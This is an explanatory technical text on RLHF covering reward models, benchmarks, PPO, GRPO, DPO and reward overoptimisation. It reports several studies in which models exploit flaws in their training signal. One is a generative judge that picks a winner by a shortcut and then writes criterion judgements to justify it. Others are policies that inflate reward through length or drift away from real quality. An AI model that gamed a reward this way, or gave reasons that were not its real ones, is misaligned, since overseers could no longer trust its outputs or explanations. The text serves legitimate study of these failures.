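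Wang and colleagues keep more of this information by predicting a distribution of scores for each response. Their model starts from random noise and refines it into a score, guided by the hidden state of a language model, and repeating this many times produces the distribution. The distributions had more separate peaks for responses on which people disagreed more. Reinforcement learning still needs one number, so a developer has to choose how to summarize the distribution, such as by taking the average or a cautious estimate that marks down responses with widely spread scores.

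### Testing it on altered summaries

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons it wasn't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Pairs of labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, but a model may be able to exceed that rate. A model that always predicted the more popular response would be right between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on whether the disagreement was confined to evenly split comparisons or spread equally across all of them.

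Reward models improve slowly with more data. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven sizes of reward model, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, gaining ten more points from data alone would take about 500 times as many comparisons. Nikulkov's models gained a similar amount from size, about 1.7 points per doubling between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters, despite the different models and data. Most of that gain came before 14 billion.

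Stiennon and colleagues also built pairs in which one summary should clearly score higher, because overall accuracy doesn't show what affects a model's scores. The table shows how often that summary did score higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a labeller's small improvement | Before it | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Original | Same summary with people's roles reversed | 92.9% | 97.2% |
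| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Title of the post | Title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Human-written | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The first three rows cover faults that word counting handles badly. People who didn't know which summary had been improved chose the improved version 84.1% of the time, barely more often than the larger model did. One edit changed "pining after a guy" to "pining after my ex", which raised the score by 0.69, doubling the predicted odds that a labeller would prefer it. That edit would raise the ROUGE score only if the reference contained the new words.

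ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of their order, so it cannot detect reversed roles. The candidate "the gunman killed police" gets a perfect score against the reference "police killed the gunman". The reward model can distinguish the two because its hidden states depend on word order and it processes the original post along with the summary. Shuffling a summary's sentences, which has little effect on ROUGE, also lowered the reward model's score in about three quarters of cases.

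The last two rows show new faults. The larger model was much worse than the smaller one at penalising a repeated title, so increasing model size did not fix every fault. The "What should I do?" test used posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where the question makes no sense, but the smaller model still scored the version with the question higher about two thirds of the time. About two thirds of the dataset's posts concern relationships, and many of those ask for advice, so the model had probably learned to favour summaries that end with a question.

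### The preference for longer text

The reward model also relies on length as a shortcut for judging quality. When a labeller improved a summary by making it shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The appendix to Stiennon and colleagues' paper gives slightly different figures for these edits (66.0% and 76.2%). When the improvement added words, the model favoured the improved version 89.2% of the time and people did so 88.6% of the time. The model could therefore recognise improvements, but it scored summaries lower for being shorter.

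The reward model's bias toward longer summaries probably has a reasonable basis, since a longer summary usually covers more of the post and labellers chose the longer of two summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter fine-tuned model 56.9% of the time. The reward model gave the longer one the higher score 60.3% of the time. On summaries from the smaller fine-tuned model, the two figures were almost identical, so the reward model doesn't always exaggerate the labellers' preference for length.

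*ChatGLM-RLHF* reduces length bias by balancing the training data. It groups response pairs by their difference in length, then evens out how often the longer and shorter responses win within each group, so that length no longer predicts the winner. Balancing works better with narrower groups, but it also removes a useful clue when the longer response is better because it is more complete.

### Public benchmarks

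Developers can compare reward models on shared benchmarks, where the better response to each prompt is already known. RewardBench, released in 2024, has pairs of responses covering chat, safety and reasoning, and a reward model passes an item if it gives the better response the higher score. Its successor, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts. In most categories, each prompt has one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from chatbot users, so a reward model is less likely to have been trained on them.

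Malik and colleagues divide the prompts into six areas. One tests whether a reward model detects made-up facts and other basic errors. Another covers exact instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A third has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model should score every right answer to these questions above every wrong one, without scoring red much higher than green.

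Scores are about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, partly because a model must rank the correct answer above three rivals instead of one. A model that wins 90% of its pairs would beat all three rivals only 73% of the time if the pairs were independent. The highest score Malik and colleagues list is 84.1%, from a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much more capable general model prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. Gemini scored much higher on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%), but the small reward model did better on safety and on spotting off-topic answers.

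These benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model ranks responses in the right order, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gap between their scores. A reward model is calibrated if, among the comparisons where it gives one response a 69% chance of being preferred, that response is preferred about 69% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) compares calibration with *RewardBench 2* scores and finds that the two rank models in related but different ways, so a model can do well on one and poorly on the other.

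Good results on general benchmarks may not carry over to specialised work. *IdeaReward* (2026) reports that general reward models do little better than chance at judging research ideas, as measured by reviews or later impact. Newer benchmarks test more than short chat answers. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) uses long research reports, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a benchmark that checks whether a reward model's accuracy depends on a text's length or on where an error occurs.

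### Reward models that write out their reasoning

A generative reward model keeps the language model's usual output layer. It takes a prompt with two responses, writes an assessment of them and ends with a verdict, A or B. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured what the written assessment adds by having one 14-billion-parameter model give a verdict immediately and then reconsider it in writing.

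| Benchmark | Immediate verdict | After written reflection | Reflection only when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| RM-Bench | 74.8% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| JudgeBench | 65.2% | 71.6% | 69.1% |

The gain is largest on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of style. The gain slightly overstates the value of writing a reflection, because reinforcement learning trained only the reflection and the final verdict, not the immediate one. Writing also takes much more compute. An immediate verdict takes one token, while another generative model that Zhu and colleagues tested averaged about 900 to 1,100 tokens per comparison. In the last column, the model skips the reflection if its first verdict is at least 148 times as probable as the alternative, and this keeps most of the gain.

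A generative reward model's judgment can depend on which response comes first, a problem that single-score models avoid, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026) tests each pair in both orders and averages the results. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) finds that most judges that use tools do no better on fixed pairs of responses than reward models that only reason in writing.

A written explanation makes a verdict easier to inspect, but it may not be the real reason for it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a model to list criteria, judge the responses on each one and then pick a winner. When they rewarded the model only for picking the correct winner, its accuracy at doing so rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but its judgements on individual criteria became less accurate, falling from 58.62% to 54.28%. The model could choose a winner by some shortcut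 and then fill in judgements to match.

To reduce the problem, Chen and colleagues used a separate model that judges one criterion at a time without access to the verdict. They rewarded the main model for agreeing with this separate model and used good lists of criteria as guidance during training. Accuracy on individual criteria rose to 65.75%, and accuracy in picking the winner rose to 76.68%.

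### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts a better policy

A benchmark is useful to a developer mainly if reward models that score well on it also train good policies. Malik and colleagues first tested this by using 113 reward models for best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With 16 responses per prompt, a reward model's score on *RewardBench 2* correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it selected.

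They then trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models, and the benchmark was much less informative. Low scores still identified poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% produced policies of similar quality. Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from a different fine-tuned model than the policy, even though both descended from the same pretrained model. A mismatch between the prompts used to train the reward model and those used to train the policy also hurt performance. A test on fixed responses predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results because best-of-n only chooses among responses that the fine-tuned model already writes, whereas PPO changes what the policy writes.

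*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues suspect that developers tuned their models to that benchmark, because scores on the old and new versions agreed less for other developers' models than for the ones Malik's team trained.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher RewardBench score doesn't guarantee a better policy, and points to length bias as one cause. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making responses longer. With a 72-billion-parameter model, lengths stayed much more stable and the policy did better on a chat benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models follow an individual user's criteria, and reports that its scores are more closely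 linked to both best-of-n and PPO results.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that reward models with similar benchmark accuracy can train policies of very different quality. Lai, Huang and colleagues trained the same policy with each of two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

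The difference may lie in the reasons behind the reward models' choices. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, a user froze during a presentation, and a reward model correctly picks the kinder reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such choices could learn to add bullet points instead of kindness. On HelpSteer3 comparisons, the reason didn't match the reference explanation for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's.

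Two things weaken this evidence. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations, judged whether the reasons matched them, and had the lowest mismatch rate of any model tested, although Lai and colleagues did check its judgements against people's. Qwen3-14B also belongs to the same model family as the policy, which may have helped. A second experiment avoids the family problem by training two reward models, both from Qwen3-14B. When training rewarded only correct verdicts, 46.9% of the correct verdicts had a mismatched reason. When it also required a matching reason, the share fell to 29.2%. The two reward models' accuracy differed by less than a point (75.5% and 76.3%), but the one trained to give matching reasons led to better policies on general tasks, science, coding and following instructions.

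## Optimising the language model against the reward

The trained reward model can score any response, so the last stage of RLHF uses its scores to train the fine-tuned language model to write higher-scoring responses. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its fine-tuned version.

### Reward minus a penalty

For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

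$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the responses y that the policy writes. In the second term, π₀ is the starting model, the frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's:

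$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. Lambert notes that it becomes large when the policy often writes something the starting model would rarely write. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible response, which is infeasible, so training estimates it from the responses the policy samples. Each sampled response has its reward reduced by β times the natural logarithm of the probability ratio. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a response, the logarithm is 2.30, and a β of 0.05 reduces the reward by about 0.12 points.

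The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate, since a very different response may earn a high score by mistake. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic in their story-writing task, where labellers judged only the style of each continuation.

The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best policy for any prompt is to write the single highest-scoring response every time, even if another response scores only 0.01 less. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly. A model that keeps a spread of probabilities also gives some indication of how certain it is, although they accept that a user who wants a translation or a summary may care only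 about the best one.

Choosing β takes some trial and error, because two runs with the same β but different random seeds can end up at quite different distances from the starting model. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues set a target divergence and adjusted β automatically, raising it by up to 2% per update when the policy was too far from the starting model and lowering it by up to 2% when the policy was too close. Researchers have tried many other ways to restrain the policy, but Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026.

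### The best possible policy

The objective has an exact solution. Maximising J is the same as minimising −J/β, which is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a set of probabilities if it added up to 1 over all responses. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x), makes it one:

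$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise then becomes KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, the best policy is π*. It multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

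Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and starting probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With β at 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 20.09. Multiplying the starting probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.54 and 2.01, which add up to 3.25. Dividing each by that total gives the β = 1 column below.

| Response | Reward | Starting model | β = 5 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
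|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| C | 3 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Average reward | | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2.02 | 2.88 |
| KL divergence | | 0 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 2.01 |

The policy barely changes when the penalty is strong, and it writes C almost every time when the penalty is weak. At β = 1, always writing C would give a reward of 3 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of 0.70. The mixture in the table does better, with a reward of 2.02 and a penalty of 0.84, for a total of 1.18. Response B becomes less likely at β = 1 even though its reward is above zero, because C's reward is much higher. Only the differences between rewards matter, as in the reward model's loss.

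The starting model also limits what this stage can achieve. If it would write an excellent response once in a million attempts, a multiplier of 20 raises that to at most 20 in a million. A smaller β gives larger multipliers. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05, at which a one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds between two responses by e²⁰, or about 485 million. The exact optimum would concentrate heavily on the highest-scoring summaries, so their models probably stayed closer to the starting model partly because training stopped after a fixed amount.

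Developers can't simply calculate π* and use it, because Z(x) covers every possible response. Reinforcement learning approximates π* from samples instead.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. They argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this stage, because training on reward alone ruins the text and a related method that moves the model towards a target distribution without reinforcement learning gets comparable results. Their account explains well why the penalty belongs in the objective, but they concede that it offers little guidance on practical choices such as β.

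### One step of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. For a language model, each token counts as one action. A training step begins with a batch of prompts (256 for Stiennon and colleagues' larger model). The policy writes a response to each prompt, and the reward model scores the complete responses.

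Next, the training program subtracts the KL penalty. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the program can apply the penalty token by token. It adds the reward model's score only at the last token.

The program then has to work out which tokens deserve credit. A value model predicts, from the prompt and the text so far, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage measures how much better the response turned out than the value model had predicted just before that token:

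$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

R_t is the reward at token t after the penalty, V_t is the value model's prediction before that token, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The table shows the calculation for a three-token response that the reward model scores at 1.3, with Stiennon and colleagues' settings of β = 0.05 and λ = 0.95.

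| Token | Policy's probability | Starting model's probability | Reward after penalty | Predicted reward to come | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.035 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.245 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write the first token, so the penalty for that token is 0.05 × log 2 = 0.035. After the second token, the value model's prediction drops from 1.00 to 0.70, which suggests a poor choice. But the response then ends 0.545 better than predicted, and 95% of that difference is added to the second token's advantage, giving −0.30 + 0.52 = 0.22. With λ at 0, its advantage would have been −0.30. Raising λ makes the advantage depend less on the value model's predictions and more on how the response actually ended.

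Finally, the program changes the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. Sampling is slow, so PPO uses each batch several times, four in Stiennon and colleagues' case. After the first change, the responses in the batch come from a slightly outdated policy, and repeated updates on old samples can push the policy much too far. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective for each token:

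$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

Here ρ_t is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and "clip" keeps that ratio between its two limits. With ε at 0.2, raising the probability of the first token in the table from 0.50 increases the objective only until it reaches 0.60. If an update instead lowers it to 0.30, the minimum is the unclipped term, and training pushes the probability back up. The same step also trains the value model to reduce the squared error of its predictions.

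Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, rescaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. With ε at 0.2, PPO averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average was −0.39, mainly because one simulated animal scored far below the random policy. The policies were tiny networks, so these results are weak evidence of how much clipping helps a language model.

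The clip limits how much the policy changes within one batch, but many small changes in the same direction can still move it far from the starting model. The KL penalty measures the policy's total distance from that model, however many batches have passed.

### Four models in memory

PPO needs four models: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and the value model. Only the policy and the value model change during training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts three models because it leaves out the reward model.

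When Stiennon and colleagues trained their larger policy, each of the four models had 6.7 billion parameters. At four bytes per parameter, the models take up about 107 gigabytes, not counting the extra numbers that training stores for the two that change. Ouyang and colleagues saved memory by using a value model with 6 billion parameters, the same size as their reward model.

Both teams initialised the value model with the reward model's weights, since the reward model had already learned to score responses. Stiennon and colleagues also kept the value model's parameters separate from the policy's. In a shared network, updates to the value predictions early in training could damage the policy's ability to generate text.

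Reinforcement learning on the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 64 GPUs for five days. That is about 28 seconds of GPU time for each of a million training summaries, on 2020 hardware. Labellers also spent thousands of hours on the project.

This stage needs no reference texts, so Stiennon and colleagues could also use posts whose own summaries they had rejected as too short, too long or otherwise unsuitable. That gave them 287,790 posts before they set some aside for testing, more than twice as many as they had for supervised fine-tuning.

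### Mixing in pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 on some public datasets for tasks such as question answering, reading comprehension and summarising. The KL penalty only partly protects against this because it is computed on responses to customers' prompts during training, so it doesn't directly limit changes in how the model handles other text.

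Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here z is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets the weight of the new term. This term keeps training the policy to predict ordinary text while the reward changes how it answers prompts. Ouyang and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the losses without lowering labellers' ratings overall. The larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse than plain PPO on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The models released as InstructGPT used PPO-ptx.

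More recent experiments suggest that reinforcement learning does not cause an unusual amount of forgetting. In a 2025 experiment that Lambert describes, Chu and colleagues trained a model to navigate using absolute directions, then tested it with relative ones. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on each step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3%. Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with models that had been through both supervised fine-tuning and PPO, so some of the losses they measured may have come from the supervised fine-tuning.

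Lambert argues that reinforcement learning trains on text the model already writes, so the model can improve at a new task with smaller changes to its other behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text from another source, even text it would be very unlikely to write. In 2026 work that Lambert also describes, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that KL divergence from the original model accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting across training runs. They measured the divergence only on the new task, so developers could use it as a warning of forgetting without retesting every old skill. The correlation alone doesn't show that a stronger KL penalty would prevent forgetting.

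### Best-of-n sampling

Three alternatives to PPO each remove some of this machinery, usually in exchange for a cost elsewhere.

| Method | What it removes | Models used in this stage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | all training of the policy | fine-tuned model, reward model | n responses for every request |
| Group relative policy optimisation | the value model | policy, starting model, reward model | many responses per training prompt |
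| Direct preference optimisation | the reward model, the value model and sampling | policy, starting model | learns only from a fixed set of comparisons |

Best-of-n, the simplest method, samples n responses from the fine-tuned model and returns the one with the highest reward. In the three-response example, C has a starting probability of 0.1, so best-of-9 returns it about 61% of the time, close to the 62% for the optimal policy at β = 1. But best-of-9 returns B 35% of the time and A only 4%, compared with 17% and 22% for the optimal policy. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so B's one-point lead over A has the same effect as a ten-point lead would.

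Best-of-n is useful for testing a reward model because no training algorithm can distort the result, but it takes a lot of computation in regular use. After about 15,600 requests, best-of-64 would have generated as many summaries as Stiennon and colleagues' whole training run. A trained policy generates only one response per request. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the benefit of more samples levelled off at about 128 for chatbot replies.

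### Replacing the value model with a group average

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes PPO's value model. The paper's reasons are that the value model is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train, because it has to make a prediction at every token while the reward model scores only the last one.

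GRPO instead has the policy write a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four responses score 0, 0, 1 and 3, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.22, so their advantages are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and 1.63. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, as in the simplest version of REINFORCE. The update then uses PPO's clip. GRPO adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so the penalty doesn't affect the advantages.

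Comparing responses to the same prompt suits a reward model because it was trained on such comparisons. The group's average reward also serves as the baseline for each prompt. However, dividing by the standard deviation can give a tiny error in the reward model as much influence as a large difference in quality. If a group of two responses scores 1.30 and 1.31, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if they had scored 0 and 10.

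When all the responses in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the reward provides no training signal for that prompt. This happens often when the reward comes from an answer checker that only marks answers right or wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to save responses with nonzero advantages and update the policy only when there are enough to fill a batch.

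Lambert notes that GRPO usually needs far more responses per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses for each question. GRPO therefore saves memory, but generating the extra responses may offset much of that saving.

*DeepSeekMath* also tested two extensions. One scores each reasoning step separately, so tokens in the same response can receive different credit. The other retrains the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% older data, and then makes the current policy the new starting model. Each round then measures the KL penalty from a more recent model, which lets the policy move further from the original over several rounds.

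### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model by using the formula for the best policy in reverse. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to give the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) still can't be calculated, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. In the example above, with β = 1, the logarithm of C's probability ratio is log(0.618/0.1) = 1.82, and A's is log(0.215/0.7) = −1.18. The difference is 3, which matches the difference between their rewards.

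A policy's probabilities can therefore stand in for a reward model's scores. Substituting them into the reward model's loss gives

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the response the labeller chose and y_l is the one the labeller rejected. Training raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could break down.

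If the Bradley-Terry model holds and comparisons are plentiful, DPO and PPO have the same optimal policy. With limited data, they can differ. PPO samples new responses from the policy and trains on their reward scores, including responses to prompts that no labeller has seen. Standard DPO trains only on responses already in the comparisons, so it doesn't need to sample during training, but those responses may come from a different model and be unlike the ones this policy tends to generate. When the original fine-tuned model isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses and using it as the starting model.

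DPO's loss can also fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose both responses start with a probability of 0.10, and training lowers the chosen one to 0.08 and the rejected one to 0.02. The policy now ranks them correctly, but it generates the chosen response less often than before. Lambert describes a version of DPO that adds the imitation loss on the chosen response to prevent this.

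### Which method works better

The original evidence for DPO came from models with up to 6 billion parameters. In one test, the true reward was a known score for how positive a film review sounded, and DPO earned more of it than PPO at every level of KL divergence. This was true even when PPO trained on the true reward, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the gap. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's to the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's about 57% of the time. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

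PPO may have done poorly in these tests partly because it is harder to set up. For chatbot replies, Rafailov and colleagues could not get a publicly available PPO model to outperform an untuned base model. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better. These results support DPO as a reliable, low-compute method for small models, but they are weaker evidence that it beats a carefully tuned PPO run on a large one.

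GRPO's first results don't establish how it compares with other methods either. It raised a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. Both gains are relative to the same model before reinforcement learning, so they don't show how PPO would have done with the same reward and computing budget.

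DeepSeek also used GRPO for its larger models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits reinforcement learning with bringing the model closer to human preferences and improving its benchmark scores, especially where there was little data for supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used GRPO again for DeepSeek-R1, its 2025 reasoning model.

The recent work on forgetting gives some reason to prefer PPO or GRPO when a model has to keep a wide range of skills. Both train on the policy's own current responses, which Lambert identifies as the source of reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Standard DPO trains on a fixed dataset, as supervised fine-tuning does, so it may protect less against forgetting. But DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses and measures every change against the starting model, so results for supervised fine-tuning may not apply to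 it.

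## Recognising when the reward has been optimised too far

The average reward usually rises throughout reinforcement learning, whether or not the responses are getting better. The reward can differ from real quality because the reward model may mispredict what labellers would prefer, or because labellers may prefer responses that are false or unhelpful.

Developers can find the first gap by asking labellers to compare the policy's latest responses with something fixed, such as human-written summaries. If the reward keeps rising while the policy wins fewer of these comparisons, the reward model is scoring the new responses incorrectly. Developers can't find the second gap this way, because the labellers approve of the responses. They need a standard that doesn't depend on the labellers' first impressions, such as questions with known answers or judgements from experts with plenty of time.

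### What labellers made of heavily optimised summaries

To measure the first gap, Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against an early version of their reward model, each with a different KL penalty. Labellers then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers liked the summaries less. Eventually its predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

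One of the overoptimised policies had a KL divergence of 250 from the starting model. Its summaries were at most 48 tokens long, so the divergence was more than 5 per token, and a typical token was about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The reward model had not been trained on any similar text.

This is the most direct evidence of overoptimisation in RLHF because people made the judgements. But it covers one early reward model, and collecting the same evidence for many reward models would take a huge number of human labels.

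### A model in place of the labellers

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of human labels by using a model instead. They treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They then trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels and optimised a policy against each one. Because the gold model could score as many responses as they liked, they could track "true" quality throughout optimisation.

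The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's reward went on rising. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

The variable d measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, a sets the early gains, and b sets how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. Both constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which Gao and colleagues used as its value. The table shows the gold reward for made-up constants, a = 1 and b = 0.25.

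| n | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |

The gold reward peaks at d = a/2b, where it equals a²/4b. Halving b would double the peak reward, but reaching it would take about 24 million samples per prompt. Most users of best-of-n with a good reward model will therefore stop well before the peak.

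Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fitted results up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a fit to results they already had.

Larger reward models had a smaller coefficient b. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly changed with size, so a larger reward model mainly allowed training to continue longer before quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

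Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result. A divergence of 10 may therefore be too far for best-of-n but still early in optimisation for reinforcement learning.

Random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality on their own. Choosing high-scoring responses partly means choosing responses whose scores are too high by chance, so the reward overstates quality. If the errors vary as much as true quality does, and both follow a normal distribution, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward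 model may learn to favour length, and the policy may keep lengthening its answers after this stops improving them.

### What later experiments added

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for true quality. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

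Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

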